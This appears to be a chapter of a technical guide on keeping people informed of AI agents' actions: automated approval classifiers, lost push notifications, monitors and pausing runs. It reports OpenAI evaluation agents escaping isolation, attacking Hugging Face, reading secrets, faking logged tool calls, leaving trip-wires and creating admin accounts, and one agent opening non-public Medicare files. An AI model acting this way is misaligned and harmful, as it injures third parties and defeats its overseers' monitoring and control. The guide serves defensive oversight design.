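One way to interrupt people much less often is to have a second model check each action and bring in a person only when necessary. Claude Code's auto mode does this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview and announced general availability in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users had set another default.

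According to Anthropic, auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Tools that only read run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. A classifier model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests, and decides whether to block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

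The classifier's fast first check errs on the side of blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second check reviews only the calls the first one stopped and lowers the share of harmless calls blocked to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands over to a person. If the run has no interface for asking anyone, Claude Code ends the process. An overnight run without such an interface therefore fails when it hits either limit, and the engineer won't know before morning unless the runtime sends a message.

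The numbers for a single run are the best argument for this arrangement. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls that reach the classifier, and one is dangerous. An operator who approves every call has to find it among 1,000 prompts. The classifier would stop about four harmless calls and, at the catch rate from Anthropic's hardest test, would have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If the runtime sent each blocked call to a person, she would see about five requests and have good reason to read them all, since roughly one in six would be dangerous.

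The 1,053-tester experiment supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on the same dangerous commands, it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 and still let 110 dangerous commands through.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users may choose their mode according to the task, and the comparison leaves out how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. In an outside test of hidden instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier can explain little of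 that result, since fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed.

### The reviewer's misses

Defenders of approval gates reply that asking people less often only moves the risk to the actions that the automated reviewer wrongly allows. Anthropic's own figures support them. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier allowed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

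In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier takes this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Only the user knows what she meant, so asking her is most useful in these cases. The shop's deletion is similar. The engineer told the agent to delete the old database, so a reviewer looking for consent would find it. But new orders may have arrived since then, and the shop guards against that with a firm rule that deletions need approval. Auto mode still applies explicit permission rules before the classifier, except those that allow almost any code to run.

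An automated miss is also harder to notice. An approval gate leaves a record of who allowed the action, but when the classifier allows a harmful action, nobody receives a message, and the first sign may be the damage. The classifier's misses may also be more alike than those of distracted operators, who overlook different things. The same classifier runs for every customer, so an attacker who finds a command that passes can use it against all of them. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for such attacks. Strengthening the classifier against them reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7% on a set of synthetic attacks.

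People may also let agents do more once the prompts stop. In the tester experiment, people missed 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%. At those rates, an operator's agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let through more than she would have approved herself. That calculation assumes she is as inattentive as the testers. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for an operator who examines each action carefully.

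Whether an action needs a person's approval should depend on how much harm it could do if the classifier missed a problem. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews by hand when the work affects other teams. Similarly, the shop could let the classifier judge the several hundred commands involved in copying the tables, and require the engineer's approval for the deletion and for the email to every customer. She would then get two requests that night instead of hundreds.

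The runtime could put a random sample of the actions it allowed into the morning inbox, so that she can check for misses without being interrupted. Reading twenty would take a few minutes. The sample would seldom reveal a miss, but reading it would keep her familiar with what her agents do. Mitchell and colleagues fear that operators will lose this familiarity, among other things.

### Data that would settle the rate

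None of these sources establishes how many requests a day a person can judge well. A better experiment would follow operators in their own work for several weeks and randomly assign them to receive, say, 5, 20 or 100 requests a day. The researchers would add a few dangerous requests at random times, with safeguards to keep them from running, and measure how many the operators caught, how many good actions they refused and how long they took. If catch rates recovered overnight, the daily limit would matter more than the cumulative total. If they were low from the first request, as with Anthropic's testers, clearer messages or more knowledgeable reviewers would help more than limiting requests.

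The other missing number is how often automated review fails in ordinary use. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. To get a fair estimate, people would have to audit a large random sample of the actions the classifier allowed. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier lets 17% of those through, auditors would have to check about 300,000 allowed actions to find 50 misses. A company with many customers could do that, perhaps with software narrowing the search. The shop can't, so it has to decide which actions to ask a person about based on what it would lose if nobody asked.

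## How realtime and push messages travel and get lost

The engineer may never see a message, even when the runtime has picked the right event and described it well. The shop's deletion request from 01:12, call 41, can reach her through a connection her laptop's dashboard keeps open, or through a push service that alerts her phone. Either route can lose the request without giving the runtime an error.

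### An open connection to the dashboard

A web page normally gets data only when it requests it. To show call 41 as soon as the runtime stores it, the dashboard needs a connection on which the server can send data at any time. A WebSocket connection stays open and carries messages both ways. With server-sent events, the browser makes an ordinary web request, and the server keeps the response open and adds events to it. These events travel only from server to browser, so the engineer's answer goes back as a separate request.

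If the engineer shut her laptop at midnight, the dashboard can't receive anything at 01:12. A laptop doesn't always close its connections before it goes to sleep, so the server may write the event to a dead connection and get no error until later.

The browser reconnects when she opens the laptop. With server-sent events, it reconnects automatically and can send the server the number of the last event it received, so the server can send the later ones. With WebSockets, developers have to build this themselves. In both cases, the server can only replay events it has kept. If it keeps the latest hundred and the agent produced four hundred progress events overnight, the server no longer has the approval request in that list, and the dashboard has to load the inbox from stored state.

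The dashboard can also miss a request that the runtime stores after the dashboard reads the inbox but before it opens the connection. To prevent this, the inbox reply can include the number of the newest event it reflects, and the dashboard can ask for everything after that number. *Push notifications*, from the realtime messaging vendor Ably, describes this method for conversations with agents. The app loads the conversation from the developer's database, then rewinds Ably's message channel to the position stored with it. Ably limits a rewind to 1,000 messages.

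An open connection can also suppress the phone alert. Ably suggests that an agent check whether the user is still connected and send a push only if she has left. But a connected browser counts as present whether or not anyone is looking at it. An engineer who starts the run at 22:00, leaves the dashboard open in a background tab and goes to bed would get no push on any device. Ably partly addresses this by having the page report her as absent when she hides it. A visible page on an unattended laptop would still count as present, so the shop should push an urgent request if nobody answers within a minute or so, even if a dashboard is connected.

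### Push to a phone or browser

A phone or browser keeps one connection to a push service, which passes on messages for all of its apps. If every app kept its own connection open, a phone's battery would soon run down. Apple runs one such service and Google runs another, Firebase Cloud Messaging. For browsers, the standard is Web Push. *Generic Event Delivery Using HTTP Push* (Thomson, Damaggio and Raymor, 2016) defines its delivery protocol.

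1. **Registration.** The engineer's browser asks its push service for a subscription. The service returns a private address for receiving messages and another address for sending them, which the browser gives to the shop's runtime. A phone app gives the runtime a device token instead. Either can stop working, for example when the user removes the app.
2. **Sending.** The runtime posts the message to that address. In Web Push, it must also state a time to live, the number of seconds for which the message is worth delivering.
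3. **Storage.** If the device is offline, the service may keep the message and try again later.
4. **Delivery.** The browser receives the message and acknowledges it. If the acknowledgement gets lost, the service sends the message again.
5. **Display.** The operating system decides whether to show a banner, make a sound or do neither.

The services differ most in what they do while the device is offline. The Apple details come from Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs*, and most of the Google details come from Firebase's *Understanding FCM Message Delivery on Android* (2024).

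| | Web Push standard | Apple | Google, on Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage while offline | Up to the time to live, or less if the service chooses | One notification per app, for up to 30 days | Up to 100 messages per app, for up to 28 days |
| After the message expires | The service must not deliver it | It may still arrive late | The service drops it |
| Priority | Four levels; the browser can refuse the lower ones | Send at once, consider the battery, or never wake the device | High or normal |
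| Replacing an older message | Same topic | Same collapse ID | Same collapse key |

Suppose the engineer's phone is in flight mode from 01:00 to 06:00, and the runtime pushes the deletion request, the notice about the customer email and the alert about the blocked connection. If she has an iPhone, Apple's service keeps only one of the three, usually the latest. At 06:00 she would probably learn about the blocked connection but not about the customer email, which goes out at 07:00. An Android phone should get all three, unless the agent has also pushed enough progress reports to reach Google's limit on stored messages. In that case, Google's service discards all the stored messages, including the deletion request. It then notifies the app that it has deleted messages, and Firebase advises the app to synchronise fully with its own server. For iPhones, the runtime can make each message more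 useful by summarising the whole backlog in it, as in "3 items waiting, the earliest deadline at 07:00".

Developers can also lose messages through their settings. Apple's sample requests set the expiry field to 0, so the service attempts delivery once and stores nothing. If the shop copied that line, a phone that was off at 01:12 would never get the request. On Android, Google's service holds normal-priority messages while a phone is in Doze, a power-saving mode for idle devices, so an alert meant to wake someone has to be high priority. Even then, Android may delay it if the app has used up its quota for waking the phone (Firebase, 2019).

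Replacement works well for reminders, since two messages about call 41 can share a topic and appear as one. But if the shop gave every approval request the topic "approval", each new request would replace the previous one while the phone was offline. A notice can also arrive hours late, so it should give the deadline as a clock time, such as "sends at 07:00", because "sends in four hours" would be wrong by then.

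### What a success response proves

In Web Push, a 201 success code means that the service has accepted the message, not that it has delivered it, according to Thomson and colleagues. The runtime can also request a receipt, in which case the service reports either that the browser acknowledged the message or that it has stopped trying to deliver it. If a newer message replaces the old one, the standard recommends suppressing the old receipt, so the runtime may receive nothing further about the old message.

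Google's reports include more stages, according to Firebase's *Understanding message delivery*, though some exist only for Android. For an iPhone, Google counts a message as sent after passing it to Apple.

| Signal | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success code from the push service | The service accepted the message | The phone stays off, or the message expires |
| Web Push receipt, or "received" in Google's Android reports | Software on the device has the message | The operating system doesn't show it |
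| "Impression" in Google's Android reports | The phone displayed the notification | The phone is in another room |
| "Open" | Someone tapped the notification | That person didn't read the request, or wasn't the engineer |
| Recorded decision from a signed-in operator | Someone entitled to answer did so | She misjudged the action |

Even at the first stage, software can record a message as sent when it wasn't. Cloudflare's *Push notifications* gives sample code for an agent that sends reminders to browsers. The code removes subscriptions that the push service reports as dead, then marks the reminder as sent, even if every attempt failed. Cloudflare shows separately how to retry after a temporary error. A team that adapted the sample for approval requests should record success for each device and treat a request with no working subscription as unsent.

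Most delivery data also arrives too late to help during the night. Google's aggregate figures can lag by up to five days. Apple offers a log for individual notifications, which can show that a phone was in low-power mode or that the user had removed the app, according to WWDC Notes' *Meet Push Notifications Console*. That log helps a developer find out the next day why call 41 went unseen. At 01:42, the runtime's own database is more useful because it shows that nobody has answered.

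There seems to be no published measurement of how often or how quickly a push reaches a phone, with a method that others could check. Firebase says that apps which don't manage their device tokens are likely to lose 15% of messages to inactive devices. It gives no method, and the figure covers people who have stopped using an app, not active users such as on-call engineers. Its documentation also includes a record with 71% of messages delivered, but only as an example of the data format. Knock's *Apple Push (APNS) API performance benchmarks* measures how long Apple takes to accept a request, but not whether or when the message reaches the phone.

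The remaining figures are anecdotes. In March 2025, a developer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that a notification sent to 89 people reached 26 phones directly, and that Apple stored 62 copies for devices it considered offline but later delivered only one of them. Another developer there described urgent alerts arriving two to four minutes late, usually when a phone switched from the mobile network to Wi-Fi. During one incident, the notification company OneSignal reported that about 3% of pushes to Apple devices were failing.

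No measurement therefore supports the 98% chance of timely arrival used in the earlier comparison of gates and veto deadlines. A team can estimate its own figure by sending test pushes to its on-call phones at random hours and having the app report each arrival. If 300 tests all arrive, the true loss rate is probably below 1%, provided losses are independent. They often aren't, since one outage or changed setting can stop every message to a phone.

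### Remote Control and alerts on the desktop

Remote Control lets a user follow and steer a Claude Code session on her computer from a phone or browser. It has two settings for phone alerts. "Push when Claude decides" lets the model choose when to send an alert, for example when a long task finishes, and a user can also ask for one in her prompt. "Push when actions required" covers permission prompts and questions. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* listed only the first setting, so anyone who configured alerts then may want to check that the second is on.

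Anthropic documents several reasons why an alert may not arrive:

| Cause | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No registered phone | Claude Code shows "No mobile registered" in its settings | Open the Claude app so that it refreshes its token |
| Focus mode or notification summary on an iPhone | The phone suppresses or delays the alert | Change the phone's notification settings |
| Battery optimisation on Android | The alert arrives late | Exempt the Claude app |
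| User typing in the terminal, or terminal in focus | Claude Code skips the alert | None needed if she is really there |

The last cause is worth testing before an overnight run, because a terminal window might stay in focus after its user has gone to bed. Claude Code can also skip alerts whenever a marker file exists. A separate tool creates this file when the screen unlocks and deletes it when the screen locks. If that tool crashes before deleting the file, Claude Code will treat the engineer as present and skip alerts all night.

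A lost alert doesn't remove the request. Claude Code keeps permission prompts and questions open until the user answers them. It also forwards some other dialogs to the phone, such as a choice of model after a safety refusal, but by default it closes those after five minutes without taking the action.

A long network outage is more serious, and its effect depends on how the user started the session. In server mode, where the command `claude remote-control` waits for connections, the Claude Code process exits after roughly ten minutes, and Anthropic tells users to run the command again to start a new session. An interactive session keeps retrying until the network returns, then reconnects by itself. In May, Anthropic described only the ten-minute exit. The agent can do little during an outage in either mode, because the model runs on remote servers, but an interactive session is the better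 choice for the shop's migration because it is still running when the connection returns.

Some network faults disconnect the phone while the run continues. For instance, a company's proxy might reject the connection after a VPN change. Claude Code retries for up to three minutes, then disconnects Remote Control and reports the reason in the session on the computer. Phone alerts depend on that connection, so a sleeping engineer would not receive later requests or be told that her phone had lost contact.

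Desktop alerts fail more simply, because a headless machine, such as a rented server without a screen, has nowhere to display a banner. On Linux, the usual `notify-send` command passes its text to the user's desktop session. Without one, the command typically returns an error, but Claude Code ignores it and the run continues as if the alert had worked. A terminal bell also goes unnoticed if nobody has the session's terminal window open. Before leaving a run on a server, an operator should send a test alert and check that it reaches a device she will have with her.

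### Messages between agents and tools

The shop's runtime may itself be waiting for another program, which has to report when it finishes or needs a decision. Two common protocols handle this reporting differently.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to one another. Google introduced it in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs it, according to Svix's *What is the A2A protocol?*. A client can keep a connection open to receive a stream of updates, or it can register a webhook. With a webhook, the agent posts to the client's web address as the task changes state, according to Svix's *How A2A push notifications work*. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes an operation for registering such an address for a task. Each agent declares whether it can send push notifications in its public description, the agent card. The default A2A server in AG2,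 a framework for building agents, doesn't send them.

The "push notification" in A2A goes to a program, so the shop would still have to alert the engineer's phone itself. The notification can also get lost. In docs.rs' *adk-server 0.9.0*, the code of one A2A implementation, the sender retries at most three times, after delays of one, two and four seconds. If the shop's webhook server takes a minute to restart, it might never receive the notification. The client can still ask the agent for the task's status, and PraisonAI shows clients doing so after either a webhook or a polling interval.

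The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now relies more on polling. In earlier versions, a server could send the client a request, for instance to ask the user a question. In the July version, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server instead answers the client's original request with a result marked `input_required`, which lists the questions. The client collects the answers and resends the original request with the answers attached. If the connection drops while the engineer is thinking, the client can send the second request on a new connection.

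For longer work, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension in which the server returns a task handle, an identifier that the client uses to fetch the result later. An example on DEV Community shows a task stopped with the status `input_required` and the question "Approve deployment to staging?" The client replies with the task's identifier and a confirmation. The July version also removed the method for listing tasks, so a client that kept a handle only in memory could lose track of a waiting task in a crash. The runtime should therefore save each handle as soon as it arrives.

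MCP's July version also lets a server send log messages only for requests in which the client asked for them. The client is responsible for detecting that a task needs a decision and telling a person. If the shop's runtime polls every 30 seconds, the engineer's alert starts up to 30 seconds late, but the runtime still finds the request even if a message is lost.

### Privacy on the way and on the lock screen

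A push notification with the text "permanently deletes 84,210 customer records" shows the engineer what she is deciding, but the text also passes through another company's servers and may appear on her phone where other people can read it.

Web connections normally encrypt messages between each pair of machines, which keeps outsiders from reading them in transit. With this encryption alone, the push service could still read and alter them. Thomson and colleagues therefore require applications to encrypt Web Push messages end to end, so that only the runtime and the browser hold the keys. The service can still see when and how often messages arrive. It can also read the topic, so the shop should use a random identifier there rather than `drop-customers`.

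Apple's service receives the notification as ordinary structured text, and any encryption of the content is up to the developer. Apple's *Creating the Remote Notification Payload*, an older guide, warns against putting sensitive data in the notification. An iPhone app can receive encrypted content and decrypt it on the phone before the system displays it, but the decrypted text still appears on the lock screen.

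The simplest protection is to leave the details out:

```
Shop agent: decision needed
1 request waiting. No deadline.
```

The message also carries the number 41, which tells the app what to fetch once the engineer has unlocked her phone and signed in. This delays her by a few seconds, and if her connection fails at that moment, she can't see the request. For an incident, the shop might accept a little more exposure by adding "possible security problem" so that she knows to get up. The message should never contain passwords or customer data.

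### Using messages as prompts to read stored state

If the push contains only a number, the app has to read the request from the shop's database. This also solves most of the delivery problems, because the app no longer needs every message, or needs them in order. Any message that arrives tells it to fetch the current inbox:

```
# Server, after storing call 41
send to open connections: "inbox changed"
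after 60 seconds, if an urgent call still waits
    push to the phone: "decision needed", 41

# Dashboard or phone app
on a message, a tap, a reconnection or opening the app
    read the inbox from the server and display it
every minute while the inbox is on screen
    read the inbox again
```

The open connection updates the dashboard quickly, and the push reaches an engineer who has disconnected. Polling every minute picks up whatever both of them missed. A duplicate message causes one extra read, and so does a forged one if the app takes the request and its details only from the server. If a colleague has already answered call 41, an engineer who taps an old alert sees that answer instead of a live Approve button. When a server restarts, every dashboard may reconnect and read at once, so each should first wait a short random time.

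Thomson and colleagues argue against this kind of backup, saying that polling or a second messaging channel negates almost all the advantages of a push service, and that delivery receipts should make it unnecessary. The objection is strong on a phone, where dozens of apps each checking a server every minute would drain the battery, and where the system restricts such background work anyway. It has less force for a dashboard on mains power, or for a single read when someone opens the app. A receipt also can't replace that read, because it confirms that one message arrived but doesn't show whether the request is still open.

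Because of the phone's limits, polling can't make up for a missed push while the app is closed. Only reminders and escalation from the server can, and if they all use phone push, they may fail together. For example, some mobile networks in China block both Apple's and Google's services, according to the marketing software company Acoustic. An automated phone call would avoid that problem.

Someone who reads the inbox after the 07:00 deadline can no longer object. Before the shop lets an action go ahead because nobody has objected, it should assume that some notices will arrive after the deadline or not at all.

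## Incident alerts, and whether losing them should stop an agent

If some messages will never arrive, the shop could have its runtime stop the agent whenever it loses contact with the people in charge. This idea is most appealing for incidents, because harm can continue as long as nobody knows about it. Engineers use "alerting" for three different functions, and whether stopping the agent makes sense depends on which one has failed.

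### Checks, monitors and messages

At 03:40 a check blocked the downloaded script's connection to an unknown server. A monitor also watches the run and can pause it, for example once the script has tried five new addresses. The alert to the engineer only reports what the check or the monitor found.

| Function | When it acts | What it can do | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Before an action | Refuse or hold that action | The runtime should hold every action that needs the check |
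| Monitor | While the run continues | Pause or end the run | The run continues unwatched unless something else stops it |
| Message | After a check or monitor finds something | Inform a person | The person finds out late |

The rule against blocking applies only to the alert message. An action still has to wait for its check. It doesn't have to wait for the monitor, but a pause order from the monitor has to stop the next action. If the shop put pause orders in the same best-effort queue as its phone alerts, an outage at the chat service could keep a pause order from reaching the agent, which would then keep running.

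Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitoring that either halts execution or escalates to people. A runtime can do both, and it should pause the run before sending the alert, so that losing the alert prolongs the pause instead of letting the agent continue.

OpenAI has all three functions. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. Chain-of-thought monitors read a model's written reasoning and its actions during a run, and a paging system calls staff. In July 2026, neither auto-review nor the chain-of-thought monitors covered the evaluations in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

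### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

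OpenAI's technical report gives most of the timeline below, in UTC.

| Date | Signal or event | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team at OpenAI | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about network activity | Responders, who trace it to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
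| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of an internal software store | Incident responders | They find that agents had taken control of the store, and they rebuild it; evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, whose automated analysis flags the intrusion | Hugging Face contains it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
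| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity | OpenAI's responders | They begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face; it goes public on July 21 |

Until then, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

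None of these accounts describes an alert that failed to arrive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. On June 27, staff received the alert, investigated it and decided to let the run continue. In late May, one team saw behaviour that the leaders responding in July didn't know about, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the team tried to tell anyone.

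The attack began on a Saturday, but Hugging Face doesn't report when the first signal appeared or when a person saw it, so it is unclear whether a weekend alert went unread. After the attack, the company improved its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It is also unclear whether an alert ended the many agent runs that stopped around the start of July 12, because METR could not find out why they stopped. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of its own alerts.

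OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A page would also have helped only if someone was willing to stop the run, and on June 27 the staff on call had advised against stopping one.

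OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders paged about the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If this rule had covered the June 27 alert, it would have required a pause, because the activity was real. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and in that time agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. OpenAI doesn't say when someone first opened the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from delivery and how much from investigation.

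OpenAI is also building a way to terminate evaluations if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This is the opposite of a veto deadline, which lets the action go ahead if no one responds. If a page were lost, OpenAI could lose an experiment, but the agents couldn't keep running indefinitely.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI discovered this only during a review of old runs that it began after the July attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest of the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

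| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by August 12 | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to the first time staff looked at it | 35 and a half hours |
| From that first look to the portal's shutdown on September 15 | About 4 days |

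The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, found it in what they call a daily sweep. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister objected to the delay and to the way OpenAI had notified the government.

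None of these reports mentions a monitor raising an alert on June 18, so they give no reason to think that an alert failed. Better delivery would have saved at most a day and a half out of nearly three months. A monitor that examined the run at the time might have saved most of the rest. OpenAI could also have sent a short preliminary warning in August, asked for an acknowledgement, and telephoned if none came. Validation does have some value, since false reports waste an agency's time. The harm here was also small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

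### Halting a machine that cannot keep its log

Some operating systems can shut a machine down when they can no longer record what happens on it. Windows has a security option for this, off by default, named "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits". After such a shutdown, only an administrator can log in until someone resets the option. On Linux, an administrator can set the system to crash when it loses audit events, or to halt when the audit log's disk is full. By default, Linux reports lost events and keeps running.

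Administrators choose these settings where an unrecorded action would be worse than an outage. One argument for treating agents the same way is accountability. Hugging Face relied on a log of more than 17,000 events to work out which credentials the intruders had touched and to separate real damage from decoys.

Another argument for stopping the agent is that it may have caused the loss. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on July 19 included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials to disable anything. But if an agent did interfere with its monitoring, alerts could stop just as they would in a network fault, and a runtime that carries on in both cases would give the agent hours to work unobserved.

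These arguments support stopping an agent when the record fails. They are much weaker for a failed push message, which is only a copy of something the runtime has already stored. If every phone alert had failed during the attack, Hugging Face's log would still have been complete. Linux's audit service also treats the two differently. It can email an administrator when disk space runs low and halt the machine when the disk is full, but a failed email doesn't halt the machine.

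A runtime can follow the same rule:

```
write "about to run call 52" to the log
if the write fails
    hold the call
else
    run the call
    write the result to the log
    queue a message for the operator     # a failure here is ignored
```

If the runtime crashes halfway through, the log contains call 52 without a result, so an investigator can see that the call may have run. If the second write fails, the runtime should hold the next call.

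The log also has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. METR found that agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. All the cases METR noticed were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless METR worked from different logs. Either way, a log on the agent's own machine is weak evidence about an agent that can alter it.

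If the shop loses its connection to an outside log, a copy on the local disk is only a partial substitute. The agent could continue copying another table and log its work locally, and the runtime would forward those entries later. The approved deletion of the old table should wait until the outside log has confirmed its entry.

The main objection to halting is that anyone who can overload the log can stop the machine. OpenAI's agents showed how easily an overload can happen when their traffic took down the internal software store on July 4. If a company's agents all wrote to one logging service and stopped whenever it failed, one runaway group could halt all of them. If each run had its own logging quota, the runtime could stop only the run that exceeded it.

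### Detecting a dead channel

A monitor or message channel usually goes quiet when it fails, but it is also quiet when there is nothing to report. A heartbeat distinguishes the two. Suppose the shop's runtime sends a signal every minute to a separate watcher, which raises an alarm after three missed signals. If the channel dies, the alarm will go off about three minutes later.

Occasional losses can also trigger the alarm. If each signal has an independent 2% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing three given signals in a row is 0.02³, or 0.000008. A new group of three ends every minute, or 1,440 times a day, so the watcher should raise a false alarm about once every 87 days. A company with a hundred such channels should expect more than one a day.

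Real losses tend to come in clusters. Suppose the average loss rate is still 2%, but after one signal is lost, the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. Some channels behave like this when a phone changes networks or a server restarts.

| Misses before the alarm | Time to notice a dead channel | False alarms, independent losses | False alarms, clustered losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2 minutes | One every 1.7 days | About 7 a day |
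| 3 | About 3 minutes | One every 87 days | About 4 a day |
| 4 | About 4 minutes | One every 12 years | About 2 a day |

Waiting for one more miss greatly reduces the number of alarms when losses are independent, but only halves it when they cluster in this way. The channel really was down for a few minutes in these cases, and the alarms count as false only because it recovered by itself. A team should therefore record its own pattern of losses for a few weeks before it lets an alarm stop anything.

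A dead push channel can't deliver an alert about its own failure, so the watcher needs another way to reach the engineer, such as a phone call. The watcher should also run on a different machine from the agent. It needs its own watcher, or at least a daily test message whose absence someone would notice.

A heartbeat tests only the parts of the system that send and carry it. A process can keep sending one every minute after the monitor beside it has stopped reading the agent's actions. To test the whole chain, the shop could insert a harmless fake incident every few hours and confirm that the monitor flags it and the alert reaches a phone. OpenAI plans similar tests for its research systems, using automated probes to regularly check that its controls still work.

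### Continuing, restricting or pausing

Once the watcher has raised an alarm, the runtime can let the agent continue, refuse new risky work from it, or pause the run. Continuing does no harm if the alarm is false, and it is the right response when one message channel has failed but another still works. But it is dangerous when the monitor has failed, since the monitor may be the only way to detect an attack.

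Refusing new risky work is a compromise. Partnership on AI suggests judging risk by the stakes of an action, how easily someone could reverse it, and how much the agent's design allows it to do. If the shop's monitor failed at 02:00, the agent could go on copying tables, but the runtime would hold the customer email and refuse to run newly downloaded scripts. The runtime should make an exception for work that would do harm if left half finished, such as putting a website back online.

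| What has failed | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One message channel | Continue, and use another channel |
| All message channels | Continue ordinary work; hold anything that relies on a person's chance to object |
| The monitor | Accept no new risky work; pause if the monitor isn't back within a few minutes |
| The connection to the outside log | Continue low-risk work with local entries; pause when local space runs out |
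| The durable record itself | Pause |
| Any of these, with signs of tampering | Pause, cut off network access and call a person |

OpenAI is stricter about monitors and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It doesn't specify what happens if the monitor fails halfway through a run. The strict rule is reasonable for agents that have already broken out of an isolated environment. For an agent that copies tables with few permissions, it would probably waste more nights of work than it would prevent incidents.

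The time lost to a pause depends mostly on how the pause ends. With clustered losses, the shop might see four alarms a day. If the runtime resumes by itself when the signals return, each alarm delays the run by a few minutes. If a person has to restart the run, one alarm at 01:00 delays it by seven hours. The runtime can safely resume after an ordinary fault, provided the monitor first reads the part of the log it missed. A person should decide whether to resume if there are signs of tampering.

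Pausing the model may not stop everything it started. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had set up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information to other agents after the agent that created them had finished. When OpenAI's responders shut the activity down on July 20, they also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. In the shop's case, the script from 03:40 could keep running after the runtime stopped calling the model. A pause for a suspected incident therefore also has to freeze the agent's machine and revoke its credentials.
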